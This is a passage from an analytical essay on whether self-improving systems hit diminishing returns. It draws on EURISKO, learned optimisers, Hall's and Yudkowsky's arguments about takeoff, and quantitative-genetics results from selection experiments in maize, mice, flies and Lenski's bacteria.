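Ken Haase, who rebuilt much of AM and EURISKO at MIT, found a more specific fault. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argues that a discovery program can continue only if its new concepts can serve as raw material for the process that made them. Otherwise it can only combine the concepts it began with, and it soon exhausts the combinations. AM's most important discovery, the concept of number, came from a heuristic called CANONIZE, which derived it from the fact that lists can be the same size. CANONIZE represented each number as a list of identical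 symbols, which had no further structure for it to work on, so it could never be used again.

A third explanation is lack of knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, concluded that learning programs fail to scale up because they know too little about the real world. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, wrote that people learn mostly at the fringe of what they already know, so a program that knows little learns slowly. He estimated that EURISKO knew about ten thousand things and a six-year-old about a billion. His next project, Cyc, therefore employed people to enter common-sense facts by hand. Lenat expected that by about the end of 1994 Cyc would be able to learn mostly on its own. It never did, which counts against this explanation. However, hand-entered facts may have been the wrong kind of knowledge.

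These explanations could all be partly right, and nobody ran the experiments that would distinguish between them. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a "methodological failure" for this reason, despite its interesting behaviour. The explanation based on representation is best supported, because the proportion of useful heuristics rose when Lenat changed the representation, but he made that change gradually over six years while altering much else.

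### Optimisers that learn to optimise

Later researchers replaced hand-written heuristics with neural networks. Engineers usually train a neural network with a fixed formula, such as Adam, that calculates how to adjust the network's internal numbers. A learned optimiser is a second neural network that calculates these adjustments instead. It also has to be trained, which raises the question of whether it could train itself.

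In *Tasks, Stability, Architecture, and Compute* (2020), Luke Metz and colleagues at Google trained a learned optimiser on thousands of small tasks, then used it to train a new learned optimiser from scratch. This worked, even though the task was unlike those the first optimiser had been trained on. But the first optimiser had itself been trained using a hand-designed one.

Metz and colleagues removed that dependence in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (2021). They began with a population of untrained optimisers, which made nearly random adjustments, and had the population train itself, with the better performers replacing the worse. Progress was slow at first, then sped up because the optimisers were getting better at training optimisers. This is a small, real example of the positive feedback that Good and Yudkowsky had in mind.

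The feedback could produce only limited improvement. People had chosen the practice tasks, the network design and the procedure for replacing poor performers, and none of these could change during the run. The optimisers were also reducing an error score, which has a minimum, so even accelerating progress would have to level off eventually, however strong the feedback was at the start.

Larger learned optimisers have since had mixed results. In 2022, Metz and colleagues trained one called VeLO using about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Rezk and colleagues tested it independently in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) and found that it was no faster than competing optimisers and did not reliably find better solutions. In 2025, Moudgil and colleagues presented Celo, a learned optimiser that needed only 24 hours of training on a graphics processor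 and beat well-tuned standard optimisers on a range of unfamiliar tasks. Celo's advantage came from researchers redesigning the network and its training procedure, which the 2021 loop could not alter. Much of the recent interest in self-improvement has moved to language-model agents that edit their own code.

### Towers of optimisers

Another approach is to stack optimisers. Most training formulas have a step size, which sets how large each adjustment is. Training is slow if the step size is too small and goes wrong if it is too large. A second optimiser can tune the step size, a third can tune the second, and so on. In *Gradient Descent* (2022), Kartik Chandra and colleagues showed how to do this automatically for any number of levels, and found that adding levels makes the results depend less on the settings people choose at the start.

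A small calculation shows why. Suppose the task is to reduce a number w from 1 to 0, and the error is w²/2. The slope of the error is then w, so each round subtracts αw from w, where α is the step size. If α is fixed at 0.01, w is still 0.90 after ten rounds.

Another level can be added to tune α. A slightly larger α in one round would have reduced the error after that round in proportion to the product of the slopes before and after it. The new level therefore adds κ times this product to α, where κ is a rate that someone must choose. A further level can tune κ in the same way, and another can tune the rate used to tune κ. In the table, all these rates start at 0.1.

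| Levels added above the basic optimiser | w after ten rounds | Improvement over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | – |
| 1 | 0.051 | 18-fold |
| 2 | 0.0069 | 7-fold |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 1.3-fold |

The first added level corrects a very bad step size. The second corrects a less important choice, and by the third there is little left to correct. Even the tallest tower does worse than simply starting with a step size of 1, which would have brought w to 0 in a single round. The tower compensates for not knowing a good step size, but every level still tunes the same simple formula.

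### The argument for diminishing returns

The compiler, the learned optimisers and the towers suggest a general argument about meta-optimisation:

1. Each level added above an optimiser tunes fewer choices than the level below it, and those choices matter less.
2. The test of success and the space of possible designs stay fixed.
3. With a fixed test and a fixed space, a process that accepts only improvements must eventually find none that it can make.
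4. The loop therefore reaches a fixed point, where running it again changes nothing.

The argument depends mainly on steps 2 and 3. If the space is finite, no sequence of strict improvements can go on forever. Step 1 implies that the gains will already be small before the loop stops.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it leaves open how good the fixed point is. The self-compiled compiler is stuck at 70 seconds only because of its particular list of optimisations, and a programmer could reduce the time by adding another. In a space as large as that of Traveller ships, a search could also keep improving for longer than anyone would want to run it. If the space is infinite, step 3 fails, and gains may shrink towards a ceiling or continue without one.

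A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy suggests how the logarithmic returns in Yudkowsky's "intelligence fizzle" could arise. If machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, the speed of progress might be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. A machine at a level of 1,000,000 would then improve only twice as fast as one at 1,000. Intelligence would grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. Its author finds such returns very plausible for machine design but says that nobody can know for sure. This is a better objection to Good than the fixed point is, because it doesn't assume that the space of designs runs out.

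Step 1 is also false of some changes at the meta level. Towers of optimisers have weak upper levels because each level can adjust only a single number. Lenat was also working above the level of ordinary heuristics when he changed how EURISKO represented heuristics, and his change decided whether the program could find useful ones at all. Similarly, EURISKO's simulations of biological evolution made almost no progress with random mutations, but progressed rapidly once the program had learned which traits ought to change together. A higher level can therefore matter more than the one below it if it changes what the lower level can search.

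### Hall's "bootstrap fallacy"

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether such failures point to a general law. Many AI researchers had come to believe so, and called the idea that a machine could improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy", because every attempt in fifty years had stalled at a disappointingly low level. Hall accepts that the systems built so far had this limit, but asks whether all possible systems must have it, or whether a learner above some threshold of ability can keep improving indefinitely.

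He gives three arguments for the pessimists besides the record itself. First, animals such as chimpanzees learn a great deal, yet they will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Second, humans do not improve themselves explosively. Third, any learner needs a bias, a tendency to prefer some kinds of explanation to others. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and a weak one makes it too slow for hard problems, so a learner that is both general and practical may be impossible.

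Hall replies that science has done what the pessimists consider impossible. An individual scientist has limited memory, a limited lifespan and fixed biases, and may get stuck. But a community contains people with different biases, some of which will suit the problem at hand. Over the centuries science has replaced one framework with another, and it shows no obvious upper limit. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build a community of such machines, which should be able to do what science does.

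The example refutes the claim that every self-improving system must stall early, but it is less convincing as evidence for improvement without limit. A few centuries of progress cannot show that there is no upper bound, and science grew partly because societies kept giving it more people and better-funded laboratories. Scientists also test ideas against the world, while EURISKO mostly had a simulator. As Lenat noted, a discovery program with a simulator of Newton's physics might find Newton's laws but never Einstein's.

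Hall thought unlimited feedback would require a whole community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, so any takeoff would be slower than people feared. He also expected the first human-level AI systems to work as secretaries and truck drivers, because automatic programming was then among the least developed parts of the field. That turned out to be wrong, since programming is now one of the things AI does best.

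### Does a protected level explain the failures?

Yudkowsky instead replies to the pessimists that the record is weak evidence about a truly self-improving AI. He argues that almost every optimiser so far, including natural selection and human science, has had a protected level, which its products barely change. The optimiser stays nearly constant, although its products can improve at an accelerating rate as each innovation makes others possible. If an AI could rewrite everything in itself that does the optimising, its products would improve the optimiser too, and Yudkowsky expects this to break with all earlier history.

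Yudkowsky also answers the objection that each equal step in intelligence might require exponentially more redesign. He argues that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, yet each step in human intelligence did not take exponentially longer. This is evidence that better brains were not prohibitively hard to find, but it does not show how well a brain could improve itself, because natural selection was making the improvements. Yudkowsky grants that analogies like these support only qualitative predictions.

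The protected level does explain why the compiler stopped improving. Self-compilation could not add to the compiler's list of optimisations, which was the part that did the optimising. Progress resumes when a programmer adds to the list, as one would expect if the protection was the obstacle. Learned optimisers are similar, because Celo improved on earlier work after researchers changed parts that the training loop did not change.

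EURISKO does not fit the protected-level explanation. It could rewrite its heuristics, the rules that rewrote them and even its control code, and Yudkowsky considered it more recursive than either humans or natural selection. He attributed its failure to a lack of "insight", the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. That may well be true, and it resembles Lenat's own view that the program knew too little, but it would mean that missing insight explains the failure rather than a protected level. Unless one can measure insight separately from success, saying that EURISKO lacked it only restates the failure. The H59 case also suggests that some protection is useful.

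Some optimisers with a protected level have not stalled, which also counts against the argument. Science has continued for centuries with the same kind of brain, and evolution for billions of years with much the same rules. Hall points out that each new structure enlarges the space evolution has to search, so if evolution worked as AM did, it should have stalled at single-celled life. He infers that some feature of genetics keeps the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and that AI researchers might be able to copy it once they identify it.

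## How selection uses up variation, and what replaces it

Selection removes variation from a population and, according to the gene-pool argument, must stall once that variation is used up. Evolution has continued for billions of years because mutation and other processes add new variation. How far a population can change depends on the balance between these losses and gains, and geneticists have worked out much of the mathematics.

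### The breeder's equation

Suppose the sheep in a flock weigh 70 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 10 kg, and a breeder keeps the heaviest 20% as parents. If weights follow a normal curve, these parents average 14 kg, or 1.4 standard deviations, above the flock mean. This difference is the selection differential, S.

Their lambs will inherit only part of this difference. Some of the parents were heavy because they ate well, and others had lucky combinations of genes that reproduction breaks up. The additive genetic variance, V_A, is the part of the variation that parents pass on predictably. Heritability, h², is V_A divided by the total variance. The breeder's equation, R = h²S, gives the response R, the change in the average from one generation to the next. If heritability is 0.4, the lambs will grow up 0.4 × 14 = 5.6 kg heavier on average than the original flock.

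The total variance here is 10² = 100, so V_A is 40. If V_A fell to zero, the breeder could still pick out the heaviest fifth of the flock, but those sheep would owe their extra weight to food and luck, and their lambs would be no heavier than the others. The equation is reliable for one generation. Hill (2010) points out in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* that predicting later generations strictly requires knowing the effect and frequency of every gene involved, because selection changes the variance the equation depends on.

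### Fisher's theorem

The criterion in natural selection is fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, rather than a breeder's choice. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness.

For example, in a population of two asexual types, half the members leave one offspring each and half leave three, so mean fitness is 2. Their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, which have a variance of 0.25. In the next generation the better type makes up three quarters of the population and the mean is 2.5, an increase of 25%. The variance in relative fitness is now 0.12, so the mean next rises by 12%, to 2.8. The increase after that is 4.6%. Mean fitness approaches 3 and the variance approaches zero as the better type becomes nearly the whole population.

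Biologists argued for decades about what the theorem means. Some took it to describe the total change in a population's mean fitness, but *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* notes that this is true only under very restrictive conditions. Most specialists now use George Price's interpretation, in which the theorem covers only the change that selection causes directly, with the effects of the genes held constant. In sexual populations, the relevant quantity is the additive variance. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains that selection by itself can only raise fitness, because a variance cannot be negative. Harmful mutations or a worsening environment can lower fitness at the same time. For example, rabbits may evolve to run faster but leave no more offspring if foxes are getting faster too.

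The theorem supports one step of the gene-pool argument, because selection cannot improve anything without variance. It does not imply that the variance must run out. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) adds a term for the new variance that mutation supplies.

### How variation disappears

Selection uses up variation by making favoured variants so common that few alternatives remain. If a gene has two variants with frequencies p and 1 − p, the variance it contributes is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when both are equally common. When the favoured variant reaches a frequency of 0.9, the gene contributes 64% less variance than it did at 0.5. At 0.99 it contributes 96% less. At a frequency of 1 the variant is fixed, and the gene no longer contributes any variation for selection to act on.

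Chance removes variation even without selection. Each parent passes on one of its two copies of every gene at random, so some copies leave no descendants. This process, called genetic drift, removes an average of 1/(2Ne) of the additive variance per generation. Ne, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised population that would lose variation at the same rate as the real one, and it is usually smaller than the headcount. If one ram fathers all the lambs of 100 ewes in each generation, Ne is about 4 and the flock loses about an eighth of its additive variance per generation.

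Drift can also eliminate the variants a breeder wants. Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, used a formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura to calculate how often this happens. Suppose a variant makes up 10% of the copies of a gene in a flock of sheep, and two copies of it make an animal 2 kg heavier than one with none. If the breeder keeps the heaviest 20%, a flock with Ne = 10 has a 57% chance of losing the variant. With Ne = 100, the chance is below 1%.

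### How much a population contains

A population can have far more genetic potential than any of its members shows. Suppose that 100 genes affect the sheep's weight equally, and that each gene has a heavy and a light variant, both with a frequency of one half. Every sheep has two copies of each gene, 200 in all. The average sheep has 100 heavy variants, with a standard deviation of about 7. The heaviest possible sheep has 200, about 14 standard deviations above the average. In the example, this is 89 kg of extra weight from genes alone. About 1 in 10⁶⁰ sheep in the original flock would be expected to have this genotype.

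Selection can still reach that point, because breeding from the heaviest animals makes the heavy variants more common at all 100 genes at once. The table applies the breeder's equation to this flock generation by generation, assuming that the flock is too large for drift to matter and that genes are inherited independently. It leaves out a temporary dip in variance that selection also causes.

| Generations of selection | Frequency of heavy variants | Additive variance | Total gain (kg) | Gain in the next generation (kg) |
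|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 40 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 27 | 51 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 8.6 | 79 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 1.8 | 87 | 0.3 |

The early generations show almost no sign of the ceiling. The second gain is 99.7% of the first, but the gain ratio k falls to about 0.85 by generation 30. A forecast that held k at 0.997 would put the ceiling at nearly 1,800 kg, about twenty times too high.

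How far the best genotype lies above the average depends heavily on the number of genes. With 10 genes instead of 100, it would be only 4.5 standard deviations above, and with 10,000 it would be 141. The distance is also greater when the favourable variants are rare. If the heavy variants in the 100-gene flock had started at a frequency of 0.1, the best genotype would have been 42 standard deviations above the average. As Robertson noted, nobody can work out the possible advance from the initial variance alone, because a few genes with large effects can produce the same variance as many genes with small ones. The 100-gene example is realistic in scale, though. Its best and worst genotypes are 28 standard deviations apart, and *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* cites an estimate, from mice and fruit flies, that selection in opposite directions eventually produces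 lines 15 to 30 standard deviations apart.

### Robertson's limit

In a small population, drift may exhaust the variation before selection fixes all the best variants. Robertson found the limit on the total response when selection on each gene is weak. Additive variance then falls mainly through drift, by a fraction 1/(2Ne) per generation, and the response falls in proportion. The gain ratio k is therefore 1 − 1/(2Ne), and the formula for a constant k gives a total response of 2Ne times the first generation's response. Half of it occurs within about 1.4Ne generations.

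The limit overestimates progress when selection is strong enough to fix most of the good variants. The next table compares the limit with the total that Kimura's formula predicts for the 100-gene flock, assuming the standard deviation of weight stays at 10 kg.

| Effective population size | Robertson's limit (kg) | Expected total gain (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56 | 50 |
| 10 | 112 | 76 |
| 20 | 224 | 88 |
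| 50 | 560 | 89 |

With Ne = 5, drift is the main obstacle and the limit is close to the expected gain. With Ne = 50, the flock runs out of better variants long before drift would have stopped its progress. Robertson suggested using the speed of the response to tell these cases apart. If the response reaches its halfway point in far fewer than 1.4Ne generations, selection has probably fixed most of the useful variants, and crossing two such lines from the same original population will achieve little.

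The limit rests on the assumptions that gene effects simply add up, the genes are inherited independently, natural selection does not oppose the breeder, and no new variation enters. Robertson's own calculations include exceptions to it, although the textbook chapter *Long-term Response* calls it an upper bound. The total can approach 4Ne times the first response for rare variants under strong selection, and it can be higher still for rare recessive variants, which have an effect only in animals with two copies. The variance from such genes rises at first as they become more common. Paixão and Barton (2016), in *The effect of gene interactions on the long-term response to selection*, extended the theory to cover interactions between genes and found that random interactions between pairs of genes raised the eventual response only slightly.

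Robertson's theory also shows that faster early progress can lower the eventual limit. Suppose a breeder can weigh 100 sheep per generation, and that Ne equals the number of parents. Keeping the best 20 gives a first response of 5.6 kg and a limit of 224 kg. Keeping the best 50 gives a first response of only 3.2 kg, but raises the limit to about 320 kg because less variation is lost by chance when there are more parents. Keeping half is best in the long run, but nearly every commercial breeder would find it too slow.

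### Mutation

Robertson's limit applies only to the variation present at the start. Mutation adds more each generation, by an amount called the mutational variance, V_M. Hill reports that for many traits and species V_M is about a thousandth of V_E, the variance from non-genetic causes. Since drift removes V_A/(2Ne) per generation and mutation adds V_M, the two balance when V_A = 2NeV_M. A population with Ne = 250 would then have a V_A half as large as V_E and a heritability of one third.

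Real populations do not follow this formula closely. It predicts a heritability of 95% for a population with Ne = 10,000, but a trait's heritability tends to be similar across populations and even across species. One reason is that many mutations are harmful and natural selection removes them. If selection favours intermediate values of a trait, for example, the variance eventually stops increasing with population size, as the equations in *Archaic introgression and the distribution of shared variation under stabilizing selection* show. Geneticists still cannot fully explain why populations contain as much variation as they do.

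Even so, new mutations alone can sustain a steady response to long-term selection once mutation balances drift. Hill (1982), in *Predictions of response to artificial selection from new mutations*, showed that this response is 2NeiV_M/σ per generation, where i is the selection differential in standard deviations and σ is the standard deviation of the trait. In the sheep example V_E is 60, so V_M is about 0.06. With Ne = 50 and the top 20% as parents, the flock would gain about 1 kg per generation even after all its original variation was gone.

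That rate takes a long time to develop, because each new variant begins as a single copy. If mutations have small effects, they add only about 2 kg during the first 20 generations and need about 170 generations to match the 89 kg in the original pool. Hill likewise concluded that new mutations would make little difference for about 20 generations, but could then be important enough to prevent any plateau. Mutation may add variation faster in some organisms. *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* cites earlier mouse studies that put the new heritability from mutation as high as 1% per generation, ten times the usual figure.

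Without mutation or some other source of new variation, the long-run forecast is bleak. *Singular effect of linkage on long term genetic gain in the infinitesimal model* (2024) notes that the gain per generation tends to zero if either the number of genes or the population is finite. With mutation, Hill's formula has no ceiling at all, but this follows from his assumption that mutations have the same range of effects however far the population has already moved. He gave several reasons why populations might reach a plateau anyway:

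- The useful mutations may run out, or the remaining ones may reduce fertility or survival.
- Natural selection may push against the breeder.
- There may be a physical limit, such as one egg a day for a hen.
- Progress may continue too slowly for anyone to detect.

The formula also makes the steady response proportional to population size, which cannot hold for arbitrarily large populations. In a very large population the same mutations keep recurring, so extra animals add fewer new ones.

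### Recombination and migration

Recombination is the shuffling of parental genes during reproduction. It creates no new variants, but it lets variants from different animals combine in one descendant. Without it, the flock could only multiply the best genotype it already had, and could never assemble the 200 heavy variants of its best possible sheep.

Barton and Sachdeva (2024), in *Limits to selection on standing variation in an asexual population*, calculated how severe that restriction is. They modelled a population without recombination or mutation, whose members' log fitness follows a normal distribution. Under strong selection, the genotype that finally takes over is on average only 2 to 3 standard deviations above the initial mean, whereas the 100-gene flock can reach 14. Even a very large population rarely contains a member much further above the mean, and an exceptional genotype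 may disappear by chance while it is still rare.

Recombination has a limited speed, however. Genes close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together, so two favourable variants that arise in different animals may compete until a crossover puts them on the same chromosome. According to *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations*, this interference becomes important when the rate at which favourable variants take over approaches one per Morgan every two generations. A Morgan is a stretch of chromosome that averages one crossover per generation.

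Migration brings in variants from other populations. Robertson analysed the simple case where a breeder crosses two lines that came from the same population and have both stopped responding to selection. Suppose each line had a 70% chance of fixing any given favourable variant. Both lines then have the favourable variant at 49% of the genes, neither has it at 9%, and only one has it at 42%, where selection can start again. The possible limit rises from 70% of the favourable variants to 91%, but to approach it the breeder must select strongly in a large enough population. If the crossed population is twice as large as each line was, the expected result is the same as if the breeder had kept a single population of that size from the start.

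Crossing lines with a common origin can only recover variants lost by chance. A migrant from an unrelated population may bring variants that the original population never had, and these can raise the limit of what selection can achieve.

### Changes to the process itself

Mutation, recombination and migration can all replace variation without changing the rules of inheritance, but evolution has also changed some of those rules. The clearest case is the origin of sex, which made recombination a regular part of reproduction.

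Mutation rates can also evolve, because genes control how accurately cells copy and repair DNA. A higher rate increases V_M and so raises the steady response in Hill's formula, but it also produces more harmful mutations. Breeders who have tried to speed up mutation with radiation or chemicals have gained little. However, Hill thought the animal experiments, most of which lasted 20 generations or fewer, had been too short for the new variants to spread.

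Researchers disagree about whether selection favours such changes because they help later adaptation. Wagner (2022) defines evolvability as the ability of organisms to produce variation that is heritable and adaptive. Selection acts on current differences in survival and reproduction, but the benefit of being evolvable comes later. A gene that raises the mutation rate can spread in an asexual population if it happens to cause a useful mutation, because the two stay together in the same lineage. In a sexual population, recombination soon separates them. Evolvability might therefore be mostly a by-product of traits that selection favours for more immediate reasons. Wagner observed that there was still little relevant experimental evidence after decades of speculation.

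Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) made bacterial lineages compete under conditions where success depended on evolving back and forth between two states. Some lineages evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times faster than in their ancestors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, and this let them switch quickly and reversibly. When the researchers changed how often the environment alternated, the mutable stretch evolved further.

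The high mutation rate affected only one part of the genome, so these bacteria avoided most of the harm that a general increase would have caused. They also faced the same two demands repeatedly, so a lineage that had switched successfully in the past was likely to need the same ability again. Under those conditions selection can clearly favour evolvability. It is harder to see how selection could prepare a lineage for problems that none of its ancestors had faced, which is the kind of evolvability that open-ended improvement would require.

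## What long selection experiments found

Biologists and breeders have tested the gene-pool argument by selecting for the same trait over dozens or hundreds of generations, and in bacteria over tens of thousands. Some populations stopped improving, but they often had plenty of genetic variation left.

### The Illinois maize lines

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins began selecting maize for kernel protein at the University of Illinois. According to *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds*, he started with a variety called Burr's White and bred one line from the ears with the most protein and another from the ears with the least. The university also bred high and low lines for oil. Each generation takes a year, and according to *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* the breeders added no outside seed in over 100 rounds of selection. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels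 in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* gives the results after 100 generations.

| Kernel content | Original population | High line | Low line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

The high-protein line hardly slowed down. *The Effects of Selection* (1915) reports that selection raised protein from 10.9% to 14.83% in about 17 years, or 0.23 percentage points a year. To reach 32% by generation 100, the line must have gained about 0.21 points a year after that. Its relative growth fell, though, from 1.8% a year to 0.9%. The low-protein line slowed far more, from a loss of 0.19 points a year to about 0.04.

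The low-oil line eventually stopped falling because oil content cannot go below zero, and Hill presumes that the low-protein line stopped because it had reached the minimum a seed needs to be viable. Neither limit has much to do with the gene pool. When the breeders reversed the direction of selection after 48 generations, the low lines responded quickly, so they still had useful variation at that point, although the test cannot show how much they had later.

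The high lines could go on for so long partly because many genes affect the trait. Geneticists crossed the high-oil and low-oil lines at generation 70 and traced the difference between them to at least 50 regions of the genome, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*. No region accounted for more than 2% of the difference. But the number of genes may not be the only reason. The imaginary flock of sheep with 100 genes had almost stopped gaining weight by generation 30, so the maize must have had more genes affecting the trait, weaker selection on each one, or a useful supply of new mutations.

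Flour beetles provide better evidence for new mutations. Researchers selected them for heavier pupae over 130 generations, and pupal weight kept rising while genetic variance fell only slightly. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* gives new mutations as the best explanation.

### Plateaus in mice and flies

Experiments on mice have often reached a plateau within a few dozen generations. In one that began in 1993, researchers bred four lines of mice for running on a wheel and kept four unselected lines for comparison. *Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution* (Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland, 2024) describes the procedure. Each young mouse spends six days in a cage with a wheel. The researchers then choose the male and the female in each family that ran farthest on the last two days, and breed them without pairing siblings. The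 selected lines came to run about three times as far as the unselected lines, but stopped improving between generations 17 and 25, even though selection continued for more than 40 further generations.

Lost variation does not seem to explain this plateau. Each line had an effective population size of about 35, so drift alone would have removed only 22–30% of its additive variance by then. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite earlier analyses that found additive variance remaining at the plateau and no sign that natural selection was opposing the breeders. In *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*, Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the runners lived as long as unselected mice and had as many offspring over their lifetimes.

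These findings are puzzling because the breeder's equation implies that selection on a trait with additive variance should produce a response unless something cancels it. Either the estimates of the remaining variance are too high, or an unidentified force is opposing the response. The lines show a trade-off between how fast and how long the mice run, but a perfect trade-off would leave no additive variance in total distance, so it cannot explain a plateau at which that variance remains.

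Mice bred for building large or small nests are a clearer case of lost variation. They reached their limits at around generation 20. At generation 46, the researchers crossed lines selected in the same direction. All four hybrid lines passed the old limits after 8–10 generations of renewed selection, probably because each original line had lost different useful variants by chance.

In other experiments, natural selection worked against the breeder. Hiramatsu and colleagues mention two in which researchers selected mice for body mass. In both, fertility and the survival of the young had fallen in lines at or near a plateau. The breeder may choose the most extreme animals in every generation, but those animals contribute fewer surviving young, which can cancel out the effect of the breeder's selection.

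Stopping selection can reveal this conflict. *Natural selection on sleep duration in Drosophila melanogaster* describes fruit flies that researchers had bred for short or long sleep. After 13 generations, the short sleepers averaged 77 minutes a night, compared with 426 for unselected flies and 681 for the long sleepers. The researchers then let the flies mate at random. Over the next 62 generations, one of the two short-sleeping populations went from 112 minutes a night to 496, roughly where it had started, and the other regained 241 minutes. Nobody had shown that these flies were at a limit, but such a strong tendency to revert could create one.

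Another test is to reverse the selection, as the Illinois breeders did. *Beyond fixation* reports an experiment on fruit flies that had spent hundreds of generations under selection for either early or late reproduction. When the researchers swapped the two regimes, each group quickly came to resemble flies long adapted to its new regime, even though selection for early reproduction had removed a substantial part of the flies' variation. *Large changes in detected selection signatures after a selection limit in mice* notes that selection experiments have often found variation remaining at a plateau.

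### Lenski's bacteria

The maize, mice and flies all started with a stock of genetic variation. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment with almost no variation, founding 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestor. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so their progress has depended on new mutations. The populations have since reached 82,000 generations (Michigan State University, 2025).

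Each day, researchers move a hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which amounts to about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the researchers freeze samples, which they can later revive to make bacteria compete directly with their distant ancestors. Fitness is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the original ancestor's during the competition, so the original ancestor has a fitness of 1.

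Fitness rose quickly at first and then ever more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves that might describe the first 50,000 generations, where w is fitness and t is the number of generations:

- a hyperbola, w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4431), which has a ceiling at about 1.70
- a power law, w = (1 + 0.00515t)^0.095, which has no ceiling

| Generations | Hyperbola | Power law |
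|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Both curves fitted well, but the power law fitted much better. When Wiser and his colleagues fitted the curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law also predicted later progress accurately, while the hyperbola underestimated it.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues then tested both curves against new data in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (2015). They ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations, leaving out three that the standard test could not measure. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the power law predicted a fitness gain of 3.9% and the hyperbola predicted 1.3%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and all nine populations improved.

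Fink and Manhart (2026) reanalysed the earlier competitions in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, measuring fitness per day instead of per generation. The long-term trend was the same, although the populations ranked differently under the two measures at almost every time point.

These tests count against only one particular hyperbola. Another curve with a ceiling could look just like the power law over 60,000 generations if it approached a fitness of 3 slowly enough. The power law must also fail eventually, since no bacterium can divide infinitely fast, but Lenski and colleagues point out that this need not happen soon. Even millions of generations ahead, the power law predicts growth rates that some bacteria already achieve.

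The power law also implies that progress will become extremely slow. It solves the growth equation dA/dt = cAᵖ with p ≈ −9.5, so doubling fitness would make further progress more than 700 times slower. Doubling the fitness the bacteria had at generation 60,000 would take about 89 million generations, or 37,000 years at the laboratory's pace.

The populations improved by different amounts. Three of the nine had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than their ancestor's, and they were the fittest three at each of the three time points. Another population had the lowest fitness at generation 40,000, so it seemed to have the most room to improve, but it gained only 2.5% by generation 60,000, the least of any. Lenski and colleagues infer that its earlier mutations had left fewer improvements within reach.

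### Why the gains shrink

The slowdown might occur because the bacteria are using up a limited supply of helpful mutations, or because the remaining mutations help less as the strain gets fitter. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, showed that models of either kind can reproduce the fitness curve, so the curve alone gives little evidence for one explanation over the other.

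They therefore also counted mutations in populations that had kept the original mutation rate. By generation 40,000 a typical bacterium carried about 60, of which fewer than 30 had probably spread without giving any benefit. About half had accumulated after generation 10,000, when fitness was already rising much more slowly. Good and Desai found that a two-stage model fitted both sets of data. In the model, mutations rapidly become less valuable at first. The bacteria then have a steady supply of mutations with roughly constant benefits, and fitness rises slowly but in a nearly straight line. The gains that Lenski and colleagues later measured, 2.4% and then 2.7% in successive periods of 10,000 generations, are compatible with this but too uncertain to rule out a continuing slowdown.

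Diminishing-returns epistasis means that the same beneficial mutation helps a fitter strain less. *Diminishing Returns Epistasis Among Beneficial Mutations Decelerates Adaptation* (Chou, Chiu and colleagues, 2011) measured this effect in *Methylobacterium extorquens*, a bacterium that can live on methanol. The researchers replaced part of its metabolism with a foreign pathway, which cut its growth on methanol to a third of the normal rate. They then let it evolve for 600 generations. The best strain they examined had almost doubled its fitness.

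The researchers divided the genetic changes in this strain into four, one of which was a bundle of six smaller changes, and built bacteria with all 16 possible combinations. Each of the four was beneficial in every combination, and on its own each raised the ancestor's fitness by 10% to 51%. But three of them helped fitter bacteria less.

All three reduced the same problem. The engineered ancestor made too much of the foreign proteins, which lowered its fitness by about 0.14 on a scale where the ancestor's measured fitness is 1. If two mutations each cut this loss to a third of its previous level, the first raises fitness by about 0.094 and the second by only 0.031, and no number of such mutations can raise it by more than 0.14. The fourth change seemed to improve the bacterium's metabolism instead, and its proportional benefit was about the same in fitter strains. When Chou and colleagues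 modelled losses and benefits separately, they explained 97% of the variation in fitness between combinations of mutations, compared with 64% for a model in which every mutation multiplied fitness by a fixed factor.

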